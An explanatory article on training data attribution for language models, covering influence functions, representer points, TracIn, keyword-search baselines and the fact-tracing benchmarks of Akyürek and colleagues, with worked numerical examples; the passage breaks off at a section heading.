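# Proponents and opponents of a query: the training examples that support or oppose a language model's prediction

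## What it means to trace an answer to training examples

Training data attribution is a family of methods that link a model's prediction to the examples the model learned from. A language model is a program that continues a text one small piece at a time, and it learns from passages of text, most of them from the web. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2025) presents TrackStar, a method for ranking every passage in a training collection. The paper's conference slides give the example of a model that completes the prompt "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of" with "Paris". Beside the prompt, the slides show the top passage from C4, a large collection of web text. The passage begins "Jacques-Louis David was a French painter born in Paris on August 30, 1748".

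The prompt and its answer together make up the query. A passage is a proponent of the query if learning from it made the answer more likely, and an opponent if it made the answer less likely. The passage about David states his birthplace, but the model may have learned the fact from other passages, because C4 contains 365 million passages and many of them probably state it too.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), explains that people want to trace answers to training examples to check where a claim came from and to find faulty data, which a developer can then relabel, remove or outweigh with better examples. Researchers also want to understand how models generalise from their training data, and *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that explaining this is the distinctive use of data attribution methods.

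### How a language model learns from text

Training begins with cutting text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The correct token is the one that does come next in the text, so nobody has to label anything. This is called self-supervised training (Vassar College course slides, 2025).

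The loss measures how badly the model predicted the text. For one token, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6; at 0.5 it is about 0.7, and at 0.9 about 0.1. The loss on a passage is the sum of the losses on its tokens. For a query, we count only the answer's tokens and leave out the prompt's, because we want to explain why the model produced "Paris".

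Next comes the gradient, the list of slopes showing how the loss on an example changes as each parameter changes. A training step moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × slope

Suppose the slope for some parameter is 2 and the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, is 0.001. The step lowers that parameter by 0.002, which alone reduces the loss by about 0.004. The same step adjusts billions of other parameters in the same way. In practice, a step uses the average gradient over a batch of passages, and most training programs rescale the slopes first, but the principle is the same.

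Tracing is possible, but also difficult, because all passages adjust the same parameters. A training step on a passage about French painting changes the loss on the David query. It also changes the loss on queries about rainfall and tax law, usually by a tiny amount and in either direction. An influence score estimates how much learning from one example lowered or raised the loss on one query. This effect depends on the state of the model at the time, so researchers use checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters that developers save at intervals during training. They can use a checkpoint to compute the gradient of any passage at that point in training.

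Most models are trained in stages. Pretraining uses a huge general collection and produces a model that can continue almost any text. Fine-tuning then continues training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lists the full training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model with openly published data. The data total about 4.6 trillion tokens, of which more than 99% belong to pretraining and only 1.6 billion to the fine-tuning stages at the end. Fine-tuning is much easier to study, since the experimenter can choose every example and can feasibly repeat the run. But in the paper behind their slides, Chang and colleagues (2024) cite considerable evidence that much of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining.

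A model can also receive text after training. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes training data, which determines the model's parameters, from material in the prompt, such as a web page that a chatbot has just looked up. A link to such a page shows what was in the prompt when the model answered. Training data attribution deals with answers that come from the parameters.

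### Stating a fact and moving the model

Suppose a language model answers "Paris" when asked where David was born. A person who asks where that answer came from may want to know which training text states that David was born there, or which training text led the model to give that answer. Two research communities study these questions, and both call their results "attribution". Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) proposed separate names in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. A corroborative source supports the answer by containing the same words, paraphrasing them or implying them. A contributive source is a training example that mattered to the model's answer, which is defined by comparing the actual model with one trained without that example.

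Corroboration therefore does not depend on the model. If two quite different models both answer "Paris", the same texts support both answers, and a search engine can find those texts, some of which may never have been in any model's training data. Contribution depends on the particular model and how it was trained, so two models trained on the same collection could give the same answer because of different passages. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a scoring method of the same name, makes the same distinction: web search can find a source that supports a text, but finding the source that caused a model to produce it requires a method that depends on the model under study.

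In the simplest case, a single passage both states the fact and influences the model's answer, but sometimes no passage does both. *TRAK* gives the example of a model that reads in one place that the largest pyramid is in Giza and in another that Giza is a city in Egypt. The model can then name the country with the largest pyramid, although neither passage states the answer. Or it reads that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian and learns the pattern it needs to call a person from Korea Korean. That sentence would be a proponent of an answer about a country it never mentions. Conversely, a passage may state a fact but have almost no effect because the model had already learned the fact elsewhere. A training text that states or implies the fact is called an entailing example, whether or not it had any effect.

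OLMoTrace, a system built by Liu and colleagues, takes an answer from an OLMo model and finds the parts of it that appear word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion training tokens. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on average. It is fast because the index sorts every position in the training text alphabetically by the text that follows, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary. In one example, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair, and the system displayed training documents containing that phrase, often with the address of the original web page. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the matches as causes of the answer. They also warn against treating them as evidence for it, because a web page can be wrong or a phrase can mislead out of context.

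### Keyword search and how to score it

Exact matching misses a passage that puts the fact in slightly different words. The usual alternative is BM25, a keyword formula that goes back to search research of the 1970s to 1990s and that Robertson and Zaragoza (2009) set out in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*. It adds up, over every word of the query that also occurs in the text,

rarity weight × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × length / average length))

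where f is the number of times the word occurs in the text, and k and b are constants. Rare words have large weights. Repeating a word helps less and less, and long texts lose points. No part of the formula refers to the language model.

Here is an invented collection of five texts for the David query, which includes the answer. Each word occurs at most once in a text and the texts are about equally long, so the fraction is close to one and the score is roughly the sum of the rarity weights. Suppose the weights are 9 for "Jacques-Louis", 5 each for "David" and "Paris", 3 each for "born" and "city", and 0 for words like "the".

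| Rank | Text | BM25 score | States the birthplace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacques-Louis David left the city of Paris for Brussels in 1816. | 22 | No |
| 2 | The painter David was born in Paris in 1748. | 13 | Yes |
| 3 | Jean-Baptiste Pigalle was born in the city of Paris. | 11 | No |
| 4 | David, a Parisian by birth, won the Rome prize in 1774. | 5 | Yes |
| 5 | Rain fell on the vineyards for most of the week. | 0 | No |

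The top-ranked text matches the query's words but states the wrong fact. The fourth text states the right fact but uses "Parisian" and "birth", which do not match "Paris" and "born". Both errors also occur in real collections. *FASTTRACK* (2024) gives the example of a query about the 100 million monthly visitors of a company called Alloy Digital. BM25 returned one correct text, one that contradicted the query, and one about a franchise that had sold 26 million units. BM25 also did much worse when the experimenters paraphrased the facts.

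Researchers can compare search methods over many queries with a single number, the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). Only the first correct text for each query counts. The query's score is 1 divided by that text's rank, and the MRR is the average score. In the table, the first correct text is in second place, so the query scores 1/2. If two more queries have their first correct text in first and fourth place, they score 1 and 1/4, and the MRR of the three is (1/2 + 1 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58. A perfect method would have an MRR of 1.

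Recall@10 looks at the top ten places, but two papers define it differently, so their recall figures are not comparable. Chang and colleagues define it as the share of queries that have at least one correct text in the top ten. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) introduced fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that taught a model a particular fact. It appears to use the older definition of recall, which is the share of all the correct texts that the top ten contains. In one of its tests, nearly every text in the top ten was correct but recall was only about 8%, which would be impossible under the definition of Chang and colleagues. The table above shows the same difference if the cut-off is two places instead of ten. One of the two correct texts is in the top two and the other is further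 down, so recall is 100% by the definition of Chang and colleagues and 50% by the older one.

Both measures also need somebody to decide beforehand which texts are correct. In fact tracing, these are normally the texts that state the fact, so the sentence about Pigalle counts as a mistake. Yet that sentence may have helped make "Paris" a likely ending for "was born in the city of". If it did, the measures would penalize a method for ranking it highly, even though the method had correctly identified a text that influenced the model.

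### Removing texts and training again

The direct way to learn whether a text affected the model's answer is to delete it from the training data, train a new model on the rest, and compare the two models on the query. Mucsányi and colleagues define the effect as the loss without the text minus the loss with it. If the original model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and the retrained one gives it 0.4, the loss has risen by about 0.22, so the text had made "Paris" more likely. If the probability instead rose to 0.6, the difference would be negative, and the text had made "Paris" less likely. The remove-and-retrain test uses this method, usually on a whole group of retrieved texts at once.

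Researchers have a good reason to remove texts in groups rather than one at a time. If a hundred passages give David's birthplace, deleting any one of them will change almost nothing, so testing them singly would make it seem that none of them mattered. Akyürek and colleagues raise the possibility that when a fact appears many times in the training data, the influence is spread so thinly that each text has only a faint effect. Chance also affects the results, since two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different models. For its own test on facts, *TRAK* averaged the results over eight models.

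The loss can change even when the meaning of the answer stays the same. Worledge and colleagues imagine a model that gives the diameter of the moon as 3,475 kilometres. If the retrained model answers 3,475,000 metres, it makes the same claim, but the loss on the original wording may be very different. If it answers "at least 3,000 kilometres", the claim is less precise. The researchers would like tests that compare the meaning of the two answers, but existing methods use the loss, which is smooth and much easier to estimate.

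Not everyone accepts retraining as the standard for every purpose. Mucsányi and colleagues argue that someone looking for mislabelled data should judge a method by how many wrong labels it finds, not by how well it predicts the outcome of retraining. That is fair for data cleaning, but asking what taught a model a fact is very close to asking how the model would differ if it had never seen the text.

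Testing every text separately is impractical because it takes one training run per text, plus one for the original model, which is more than 365 million runs for C4. Chang and colleagues note that pretraining a large model is expensive to do even once. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still describe finding the most influential training data as a fundamental open problem. Most methods that work at this scale avoid retraining by using the gradients of a single trained model to estimate what effect adding or removing a text would have had.

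## 2017 to 2020: helpful and harmful examples are defined and renamed

In the 1970s and 1980s, statisticians developed influence functions, which estimate how a fitted model would change if one data point carried slightly more or less weight, without retraining it. Their datasets were small, and one experiment from 1980 had only 24 data points. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) applied the technique to neural networks and other modern models to estimate how a prediction would change if a particular example had not been in the training data.

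Koh and Liang's experiments used classifiers, models that assign a probability to every label on a fixed list. For a classifier, the query is an input, such as a photograph, with a label, and the loss depends on the probability of that label. Koh and Liang called a training example helpful if removing it would raise the loss on the query, and harmful if removing it would lower the loss.

### Influence functions

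The formula is easiest to see in a model with a single parameter. Suppose training has brought the average loss to its lowest point, so that the slopes of all the training examples average zero. Removing one example with slope g from a collection of n upsets this balance by g/n. The parameter then moves until the slopes of the remaining examples balance again. How far it moves depends on the curvature h, which is the rate at which the average slope changes as the parameter moves. The distance is g / (n × h). If the loss on the query has slope q, it changes by about

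q × g / (n × h)

With q = 2, g = 3 and n = 1,000, a curvature of 4 gives a rise of 0.0015 and a curvature of 0.5 gives a rise of 0.012. Koh and Liang describe the curvature as the "resistance" of the other training examples. When this resistance is low, removing one example moves the parameter further.

In a model with many parameters, q and g become gradients. The curvature becomes the Hessian, a table with a row and a column for every parameter, whose entries show how the slope for one parameter changes as another parameter moves. Multiplying by the inverse of this table takes the place of dividing by h:

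influence = (1/n) × query gradient · inverse Hessian × training gradient

The raised dot is a dot product, which means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the results. A positive influence means that the example is helpful. The Hessian takes the most computation. It has about 58 billion entries for a network with 240,000 parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. Koh and Liang therefore approximated the product of the inverse Hessian and the query gradient without building the full Hessian, and then reused that product for every training example.

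The derivation assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. Neural networks usually meet neither condition, so Koh and Liang compared the estimates with the effects of actually removing examples from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For a simple linear classifier, the predicted and actual changes matched closely. For a neural network with 2,616 parameters that had not fully converged, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images, where 1 would be perfect agreement. However, they measured the actual changes for this network by removing each image and continuing training from the existing parameters. These changes are easier to predict than those from retraining from scratch without the image.

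Later researchers had less success with larger networks. In the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) report that changes in a network's width, depth and starting parameters can make influence functions less accurate. They also describe an explanation by Bae and colleagues, who found that influence functions are closer to the effect of removing an example while keeping the model's predictions near their old values, which they estimate accurately, than to the effect of full retraining.

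Koh and Liang also showed that a helpful example need not resemble the query. Some of the training images that most helped one network to recognise a fish were photographs of dogs. For a handwritten 7, one of the harmful training images was another 7, written so differently that training on it made the label "7" less likely for the query.

In another experiment, they trained a model to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children under ten from the training data. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children. For one of these misclassified children, the four training records were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential record. The record of the child who had not been readmitted was helpful, and the other three were harmful. Nothing was wrong with those three records, which were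 harmful only in the sense that they raised the loss on this query.

### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) used a different method in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*. A neural network classifier turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Its last layer multiplies the features by weights to give each label a raw score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

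Yeh and colleagues proved that the raw score for a label can be split exactly into one contribution from each training example:

raw score = sum over training examples of α × (example's features · query's features)

This requires training the last layer with a penalty on large weights until the gradient is zero. At that point the pull of the penalty balances the pull of the training examples, so the weights are themselves a weighted sum of the examples' features. The number α is

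α = −(1 / (2λn)) × slope of the example's loss with respect to its own raw score for the label

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the example carries the label in question, a higher raw score would reduce its loss, so the slope is negative and α is positive. If it carries another label, α is negative. An image of a zebra therefore lowers the antelope score of any image with similar features.

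Yeh and colleagues called examples with positive contributions excitatory and those with negative contributions inhibitory. In one experiment, a network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. All 12 had the same four training images among their most inhibitory examples. These images had labels such as "zebra" and "elephant" but also showed antelopes. Training on them had led the network to lower the antelope score when a small antelope appeared beside a larger animal.

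Representer points were much faster to compute than influence functions. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, preparing the last layer took about 7 seconds and each query then took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds per query for influence functions. Representer points also gave usable scores for the more than 30% of test images where influence functions gave every training image a score of exactly zero, because the loss on the query was so flat that its gradient had vanished. However, representer points cover only the last layer. Preparing that layer also alters the model slightly, so the explanation may not be entirely faithful to the original model.

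### Why the names changed

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced the terms "proponent" and "opponent", along with a method called TracIn. A proponent has a positive influence score and an opponent a negative one.

Pruthi and colleagues wanted more neutral words because the label of a query can be wrong. If a test photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", training images of dogs count as helpful because they reduce the loss on that wrong label, while good images of cats count as harmful. The same problem arises when a language model gives a false answer, such as that Jacques-Louis David was born in Lyon. A researcher will want to find the texts that made "Lyon" more likely, but "helpful" is a strange name for them.

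"Excitatory" and "inhibitory" are neutral too, but they describe a training example's effect on a label's score, whereas "proponent" and "opponent" describe its effect on the loss. If the model predicts the correct label, raising that label's score reduces the loss, so excitatory examples are proponents. Pruthi and colleagues point out that the terms swap for misclassified queries, where excitatory examples are opponents and inhibitory ones are proponents. For example, if the model predicts "deer" for an image of an antelope, a training image that raises the deer score is excitatory for the prediction but increases the loss by making "antelope" less likely.

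This holds only for the score of the label the model predicted. In the antelope experiment, Yeh and colleagues examined the score of the correct label, so their four inhibitory images were opponents even though the prediction was wrong.

### Crediting each training step

TracIn begins with what happened during training. Suppose each training step uses one example, and someone measures the loss on the query before and after every step. If a step reduces the loss, the example gets credit for the reduction. If the loss rises, the example gets a negative credit. The exact version of the score, TracInIdeal, adds up these changes over all the steps that used the example:

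TracInIdeal = sum over steps that used the example of (query loss before the step − query loss after it)

Pruthi and colleagues state as a lemma that the scores of all training examples add up to the total reduction in the query's loss. This holds for any run because each step starts from the loss at which the previous step ended, so the intermediate values cancel. For example, in a run with three steps, example A might reduce the query's loss from 2.0 to 1.5, example B might raise it to 1.6, and A might then reduce it to 0.9. A's score is 0.5 + 0.7 = 1.2, and B's is −0.1. They add up to 1.1, the difference between the first loss and the last.

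TracInIdeal is impractical, because an experimenter would have to choose every query before training began. Pruthi and colleagues therefore replaced the measured change with an estimate. When a parameter moves a little, the loss changes by roughly its slope times the movement. Adding this up over all the parameters gives the dot product of the query gradient and the movement. In ordinary gradient descent, the movement is minus the learning rate times the training gradient, so

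reduction in query loss ≈ learning rate × (query gradient · training gradient)

This first-order approximation ignores the curvature of the loss surface, and its error shrinks with the square of the learning rate. The dot product is positive if a small gradient step on the training example would also reduce the loss on the query. Influence functions use the same two gradients with the inverse Hessian between them, while TracIn needs no Hessian and does not assume that training has converged.

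Real training steps use a batch of examples. Without the approximation, there is no obvious way to divide one change in the loss among the members of a batch. With it, the division is simple, because the step uses the average of the examples' gradients. Each of the b examples in a batch gets its own share:

TracIn = sum over batches containing the example of (learning rate / b) × (query gradient · training gradient)

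This formula still requires the parameters at every step, and developers normally save only occasional checkpoints. The practical version, TracInCP, is therefore a sum over checkpoints:

TracInCP = sum over checkpoints of learning rate × (query gradient · training gradient)

It assumes that training uses every example exactly once between two checkpoints, that the learning rate stays constant in that interval, and that the gradients at the next checkpoint are close to those at the step that used the example. It also omits the batch size, which doesn't change the ranking if the batch size is the same throughout.

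The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, but most large models are trained with optimisers that rescale each slope and carry over some of the previous movement. Pruthi and colleagues expected the checkpoint formula to keep its form with such optimisers, but Hammoudeh and Lowd say it would have to change a good deal. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) treats mismatches in the optimiser, batch composition and learning rate schedule as main sources of error in TracIn and its successors.

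Pruthi and colleagues advise taking checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, because the loss fluctuates early in training and the gradients are tiny after convergence. In their MNIST experiments, scores from a single checkpoint in the middle of training agreed better with the step-by-step version than scores from the last checkpoint did. An example's score can also be positive at one checkpoint and negative at another, and summing over checkpoints hides this.

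### An example with three cities

Suppose a model must complete "Jacques-Louis David was born in the city of" with Paris, Lyon or Rome. It gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the query's answer is Paris. This example uses only the last layer to keep the arithmetic short.

Pruthi and colleagues show that, for a layer of this kind, the dot product of two texts' gradients equals the dot product of their features times the dot product of their errors. A text's error is the list of probabilities minus the target list, which has 1 for the correct city and 0 for the others. The query's error is (0.6 − 1, 0.3, 0.1), or (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1).

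If three training texts have the same features as the query, and those features have length one, the dot product of the features is 1 and the score is the dot product of the errors. For a training text whose next word is "Lyon", the error is (0.6, −0.7, 0.1), and the score is −0.24 − 0.21 + 0.01 = −0.44. The table shows all three scores and how one step with a learning rate of 0.1 affects the query, whose loss starts at 0.511.

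| City in the training text | Error | Score | Estimated change in loss | Exact change in loss | New probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) | +0.26 | −0.026 | −0.0255 | 0.615 |
| Lyon | (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) | −0.44 | +0.044 | +0.0457 | 0.573 |
| Rome | (0.6, 0.3, −0.9) | −0.24 | +0.024 | +0.0250 | 0.585 |

The estimates are close to the exact changes. The Paris text is a proponent and the other two are opponents. The Lyon text is the stronger opponent because Lyon was already the main alternative to Paris. The Rome text makes Paris less likely, but it also makes Lyon less likely, which partly offsets the drop for Paris.

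None of these texts has to be about David. The sentence about Pigalle's birth in Paris would be a proponent because it has the same target and similar features, since its wording before the city's name is similar. A true sentence about somebody born in Lyon would be an opponent. If the features are less alike, the scores shrink in proportion, so with a feature dot product of 0.2 the Pigalle sentence would score 0.052. The keyword formula BM25 would also give points for the shared words, but it would never give a text a negative score for naming the wrong city.

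The scores also depend on how much probability the model already gives the correct answer. If the probabilities were 0.98, 0.015 and 0.005, the Paris text would score only 0.00065, or 1/400 of its earlier score, while the Lyon text would still score −0.034. This loss of signal is called saturation. It is especially strong for proponents with the same answer as the query, because the model's errors on the proponent and on the query are then both close to zero.

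### Testing the scores

Pruthi and colleagues had no correct influence scores to compare theirs against, so they used a test that Koh and Liang had already tried on email. The test ranks training examples by self-influence, the influence of an example on its own loss. A mislabeled example should rank near the top because it is usually an outlier. Few other examples support its label, so the model can learn the label only from the example itself. Koh and Liang had flipped 10% of the labels on 4,147 training emails, some of them spam. Checking emails in order of self-influence repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss.

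For the CIFAR-10 version, Pruthi and colleagues trained a network on the correct data. They then replaced the labels of 10% of the images with the network's highest-scoring wrong label for each image, so that the mistakes were plausible. Training on the altered data reduced test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. The researchers ranked the 50,000 training images by self-influence, using the last layer and every 30th checkpoint. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and representer points and an expected 20% for a random order.

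That result clearly supports using TracIn for data cleaning, but it is only weak evidence that TracIn can find the training examples that led a model to a particular answer. In self-influence, the query and the training example are the same, so the score is the gradient's dot product with itself, or its squared length, which can't be negative. In the three-city example, a text with the target Paris has a self-influence of 0.26, and a text with the target Rome has 1.26. The test therefore shows that TracIn can find examples with large gradients, but it doesn't measure whether one text influenced the answer to a different query.

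Using only the last layer was also controversial. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) argues that last-layer scores suffer from cancellation, where different examples get large scores of opposite sign that largely offset each other, and that deleting the top examples often changes the model's behaviour very little. It proposes using the word embedding layer instead, the network's first layer, which turns each word into numbers. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) disputes this reasoning and proves that including weights with strong cancellation can sometimes improve the scores, which makes cancellation an unreliable guide to which layer to use.

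Another test examined the first-order approximation directly. Pruthi and colleagues trained a network with 240,000 parameters on MNIST and chose 100 test images at random. For every training step and test image, they compared the estimated change in the loss with the actual change, and found a correlation of 0.978. This strongly supports the approximation, at least for a small network, but the test did not check how the formula divides the total effect of each batch among its examples.

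They also inspected the proponents and opponents of a random sample of MNIST test images. TracInCP and representer points both found proponents that looked like the query. TracInCP's opponents were different digits that matched the query almost pixel for pixel, while those from representer points sometimes looked quite different from it. A close lookalike with another label is a plausible opponent, since the network has to learn to tell the two apart. But looking plausible does not prove influence, and Koh and Liang's helpful dogs would not have looked plausible.

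In a text experiment, Pruthi and colleagues trained a classifier to sort 560,000 short descriptions from Wikipedia into 14 categories, such as "artist" and "office holder". For a passage about Manuel Azaña, a president of Spain, the top opponents were three passages about artists with a connection to politics. One was about the Polish poet and politician Mikołaj Rej, and another was about the Irish musician David Kitt, whose father was a politician. These passages had correct labels, but they were opponents because they linked political words to the category "artist".

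To get readable lists, Pruthi and colleagues had to leave out training examples that the model misclassified. These examples have large gradients, so they rank as strong proponents or opponents of many queries. Researchers later dealt with this problem by scaling every gradient to length one.

### Credit and counterfactual

Influence functions estimate what the model would have done without a training example, whereas TracIn credits the example with what happened when training used it. Pruthi and colleagues argued that the counterfactual estimate is worse when the training data contain copies of an example, since deleting one copy will probably change nothing.

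In an invented training run, a text and its exact copy are the only texts that affect the loss on the query. Whichever comes first reduces the loss from 2.0 to 0.8, and the other reduces it from 0.8 to 0.5. If the experimenter deletes either one and trains again, the remaining one reduces the loss from 2.0 to 0.8. If the experimenter deletes both, the loss stays at 2.0.

| Measure | Copy that came first | Copy that came second | Sum |
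|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for the training steps (TracInIdeal) | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Effect of deleting only this copy | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Together the copies reduced the loss by 1.5, but deleting them one at a time accounts for only 0.6 of that. The credits add up correctly, but two identical texts get different credits merely because one came first. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that the TracInIdeal scores of identical examples can differ by several orders of magnitude. TracInCP gives identical examples the same score, because their gradients are identical at every checkpoint. Pruthi and colleagues suggest that ignoring the order of examples in one particular run makes TracInCP better, in a sense, than TracInIdeal, which it approximates.

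The Shapley value, from game theory, also treats the copies alike. It averages the effect of adding an example to every possible subset of the other examples. Its drawback is that an exact calculation can require training up to 2ⁿ models for n examples, which is more than a thousand models for ten examples.

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, agreed that it is misleading to call two near-copies uninfluential just because deleting either one changes little. But they objected to giving an example all the credit for a step, because the change in the loss also depends on the state of the model at that moment. In the table, the first copy was credited with 1.2 only because the model had not yet learned the answer.

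Their solution was to average the scores over several states of the model. To show why this was needed, they trained small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and compared the scores from runs with different starting parameters. The correlation between runs was 0.04 for deleting an example and retraining, 0.57 for TracInIdeal and 0.78 for TracInCP. When only the order of the training data changed, the correlations were 0.11, 0.35 and 0.85. These results suggest that single deletions are a poor standard for judging other methods. But stable scores aren't necessarily correct, and the most stable methods in the comparison did worst at detecting training data that an attacker had tampered with.

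Sundararajan, who had also worked on TracIn, and Krichene found an even larger difference in a film recommendation system (*Reciprocity in Machine Learning*, 2022). They measured how much each person's ratings improved the recommendations for everybody else, and repeated the measurement on ten random divisions of the data. They then calculated a signal-to-noise ratio, the average measurement divided by its spread, which is higher when the results are more reliable. With deletion and retraining, 90% of people had a ratio below 0.49, so the measurements were mostly noise. With TracIn, 90% had a ratio above 76.

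In the same work, Sundararajan and Krichene trained a model of diabetes for 1,000 steps instead of 200. The loss on new data changed by only about 1%, but the credits kept growing. After convergence, the gradients of individual examples can still be large even though they almost cancel out, so TracIn records large positive and negative credits while the model barely changes. A large credit therefore does not show that the final model would be much different without the example.

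Deleting a single training example has a real effect, but it is hard to measure. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes an experiment that removed single examples from a small dataset about concrete. Individual runs were so noisy that they showed almost nothing. Averaged over very many runs, the deletions had slightly different effects, which a gradient-based method could predict.

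Inexact copies can cause this problem too. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) examines how near-duplicates of a text might reduce the measured effect of including it. For a fact that many web pages repeat, credit is therefore a more sensible way to identify which texts the model learned it from. But to find out whether the model would know the fact without those texts, the experimenter has to remove all the copies together.

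Predicting the effect of such a removal is harder than scoring one text. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, point out that removing a whole group can change the parameters so much that the usual influence function is no longer accurate. For linear models, they improved the estimates by adding terms for the interactions between examples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that ranking texts one by one and taking the top of the list leaves these interactions out. In the table above, adding the effects of the two single deletions predicts an effect of 0.6 for removing both copies, but the real effect is 1.5.

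More recent methods combine the two ideas by estimating how one particular run would have changed if a training example had been removed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes between removing an example from the whole dataset and removing it at a single training step. The same example can have different effects at different steps, so a score for one step makes sense even if another copy appears later.

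MAGIC, a method from 2025, calculates how the loss on a query would change if each training example had slightly more or less weight. It does this by working backwards through every step of the training run, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains. Unlike TracIn, it accounts for how each step alters all the later ones, but it is not yet reliable over long runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) applied MAGIC to a full training run of an 86-million-parameter model, and the scores agreed with actual retraining little better than chance. Over shorter stretches, the rankings predicted the effect of retraining for the same run, but not for runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser.

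## 2022 and 2023: the first tests on facts and the dispute over what counts as a proponent

Before 2022, researchers had tested influence scores mostly on classifiers, with tasks such as finding mislabelled images. Testing the scores on facts is harder because nobody knows which passages in a pretraining collection taught a model that, for example, Jacques-Louis David was born in Paris, so there is no correct ranking to compare with. Akyürek and colleagues avoided this problem by teaching a model the facts and then checking whether each method could find the sentences they had used.

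### Teaching a model new facts

Their procedure, which they call novel fact injection, starts with a pretrained model and a large set of factual queries. They note which queries the model gets wrong, fine-tune it on sentences that state the facts, and keep the queries it has learned to answer. They label the sentences stating each fact as its true proponents. They reason that the model must have learned these facts during fine-tuning, and that the sentences stating them are the obvious source.

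Akyürek and colleagues pointed out two gaps in this reasoning. First, knowing a fact is a matter of degree, and it is unclear whether a model that gives the right answer a 10% probability knows it. Second, a model can infer one fact from another. It might learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that gives his birthplace as Honolulu, but the labels mostly cover sentences that state the fact literally.

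They built two datasets. FTRACE-TREX contains real facts from TREx, a collection of sentences from Wikipedia article summaries. TREx lists the facts each sentence expresses as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Paris, capital of, France. The researchers made 1,560,453 training examples by blanking out the subject or the object in these sentences. "Paris is the capital of France" becomes "___ is the capital of France", with the answer "Paris", and "Paris is the capital of ___", with the answer "France". The 31,479 queries come from LAMA, another dataset, which states each fact with a simple template, as in "Mishal Husain works for ___". A query has 83 labelled proponents on average, counting different blanks in the same sentence separately.

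FTRACE-SYNTH contains invented facts about 5,000 imaginary entities named only by number. Each name has four spellings; entity 4, for example, appears as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" or "entity-IV". The researchers linked the entities at random, using 37 relations from the real dataset, each worded in two ways. No model could have learned these facts beforehand, and no fact implies another.

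Akyürek and colleagues give an example in which the query is "entity-3300 was written in ___" and the answer is "entity-CMXCVII". One training example, with its blanks filled in, includes the clause "CMXCVII-entity is the writing place of entity-MMMCCC", which states the same fact because MMMCCC is 3300 in Roman numerals. The BM25 program in this experiment split text into words at the spaces, and when the text is split this way, the clause shares no words with the query or its answer.

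The model was mT5-base, which has 580 million parameters. It reads a text with a gap and writes the missing words, whereas most current language models only continue a text. Fine-tuning on the real facts raised the share of queries with the right answer among the model's top three guesses from 24.3% to 47.4%. For the invented facts, the share rose from 0% to 81%. The main tests used only queries where the right answer was not among the top three guesses before fine-tuning but was the first guess afterwards.

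### Ranking a short list of candidates

Scoring a few hundred texts with TracIn took Akyürek and colleagues about 15 minutes per query, and at that rate all 1.56 million examples would have taken more than a month. They therefore gave each query its own candidate set, made up of:

- all the labelled proponents
- the top 100 results from BM25
- 100 random examples with the same answer as the query
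- 100 random examples of any kind.

They included the third group because they had noticed that the model-based methods tended to retrieve examples with the same answer.

A method's score on this short list is an upper bound on its score for the full collection. Suppose TracIn ranks a correct sentence first among 400 candidates. Some of the million or so examples left off the list might rank above it and push it down to 50th place. Adding them could not raise TracIn's score, because every correct sentence is already on the list. BM25's score is exact, because the list includes BM25's top 100. So any method that loses to BM25 on the short list would also lose on the full collection, but a win on the short list might not hold up there.

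### Keyword search wins on real facts

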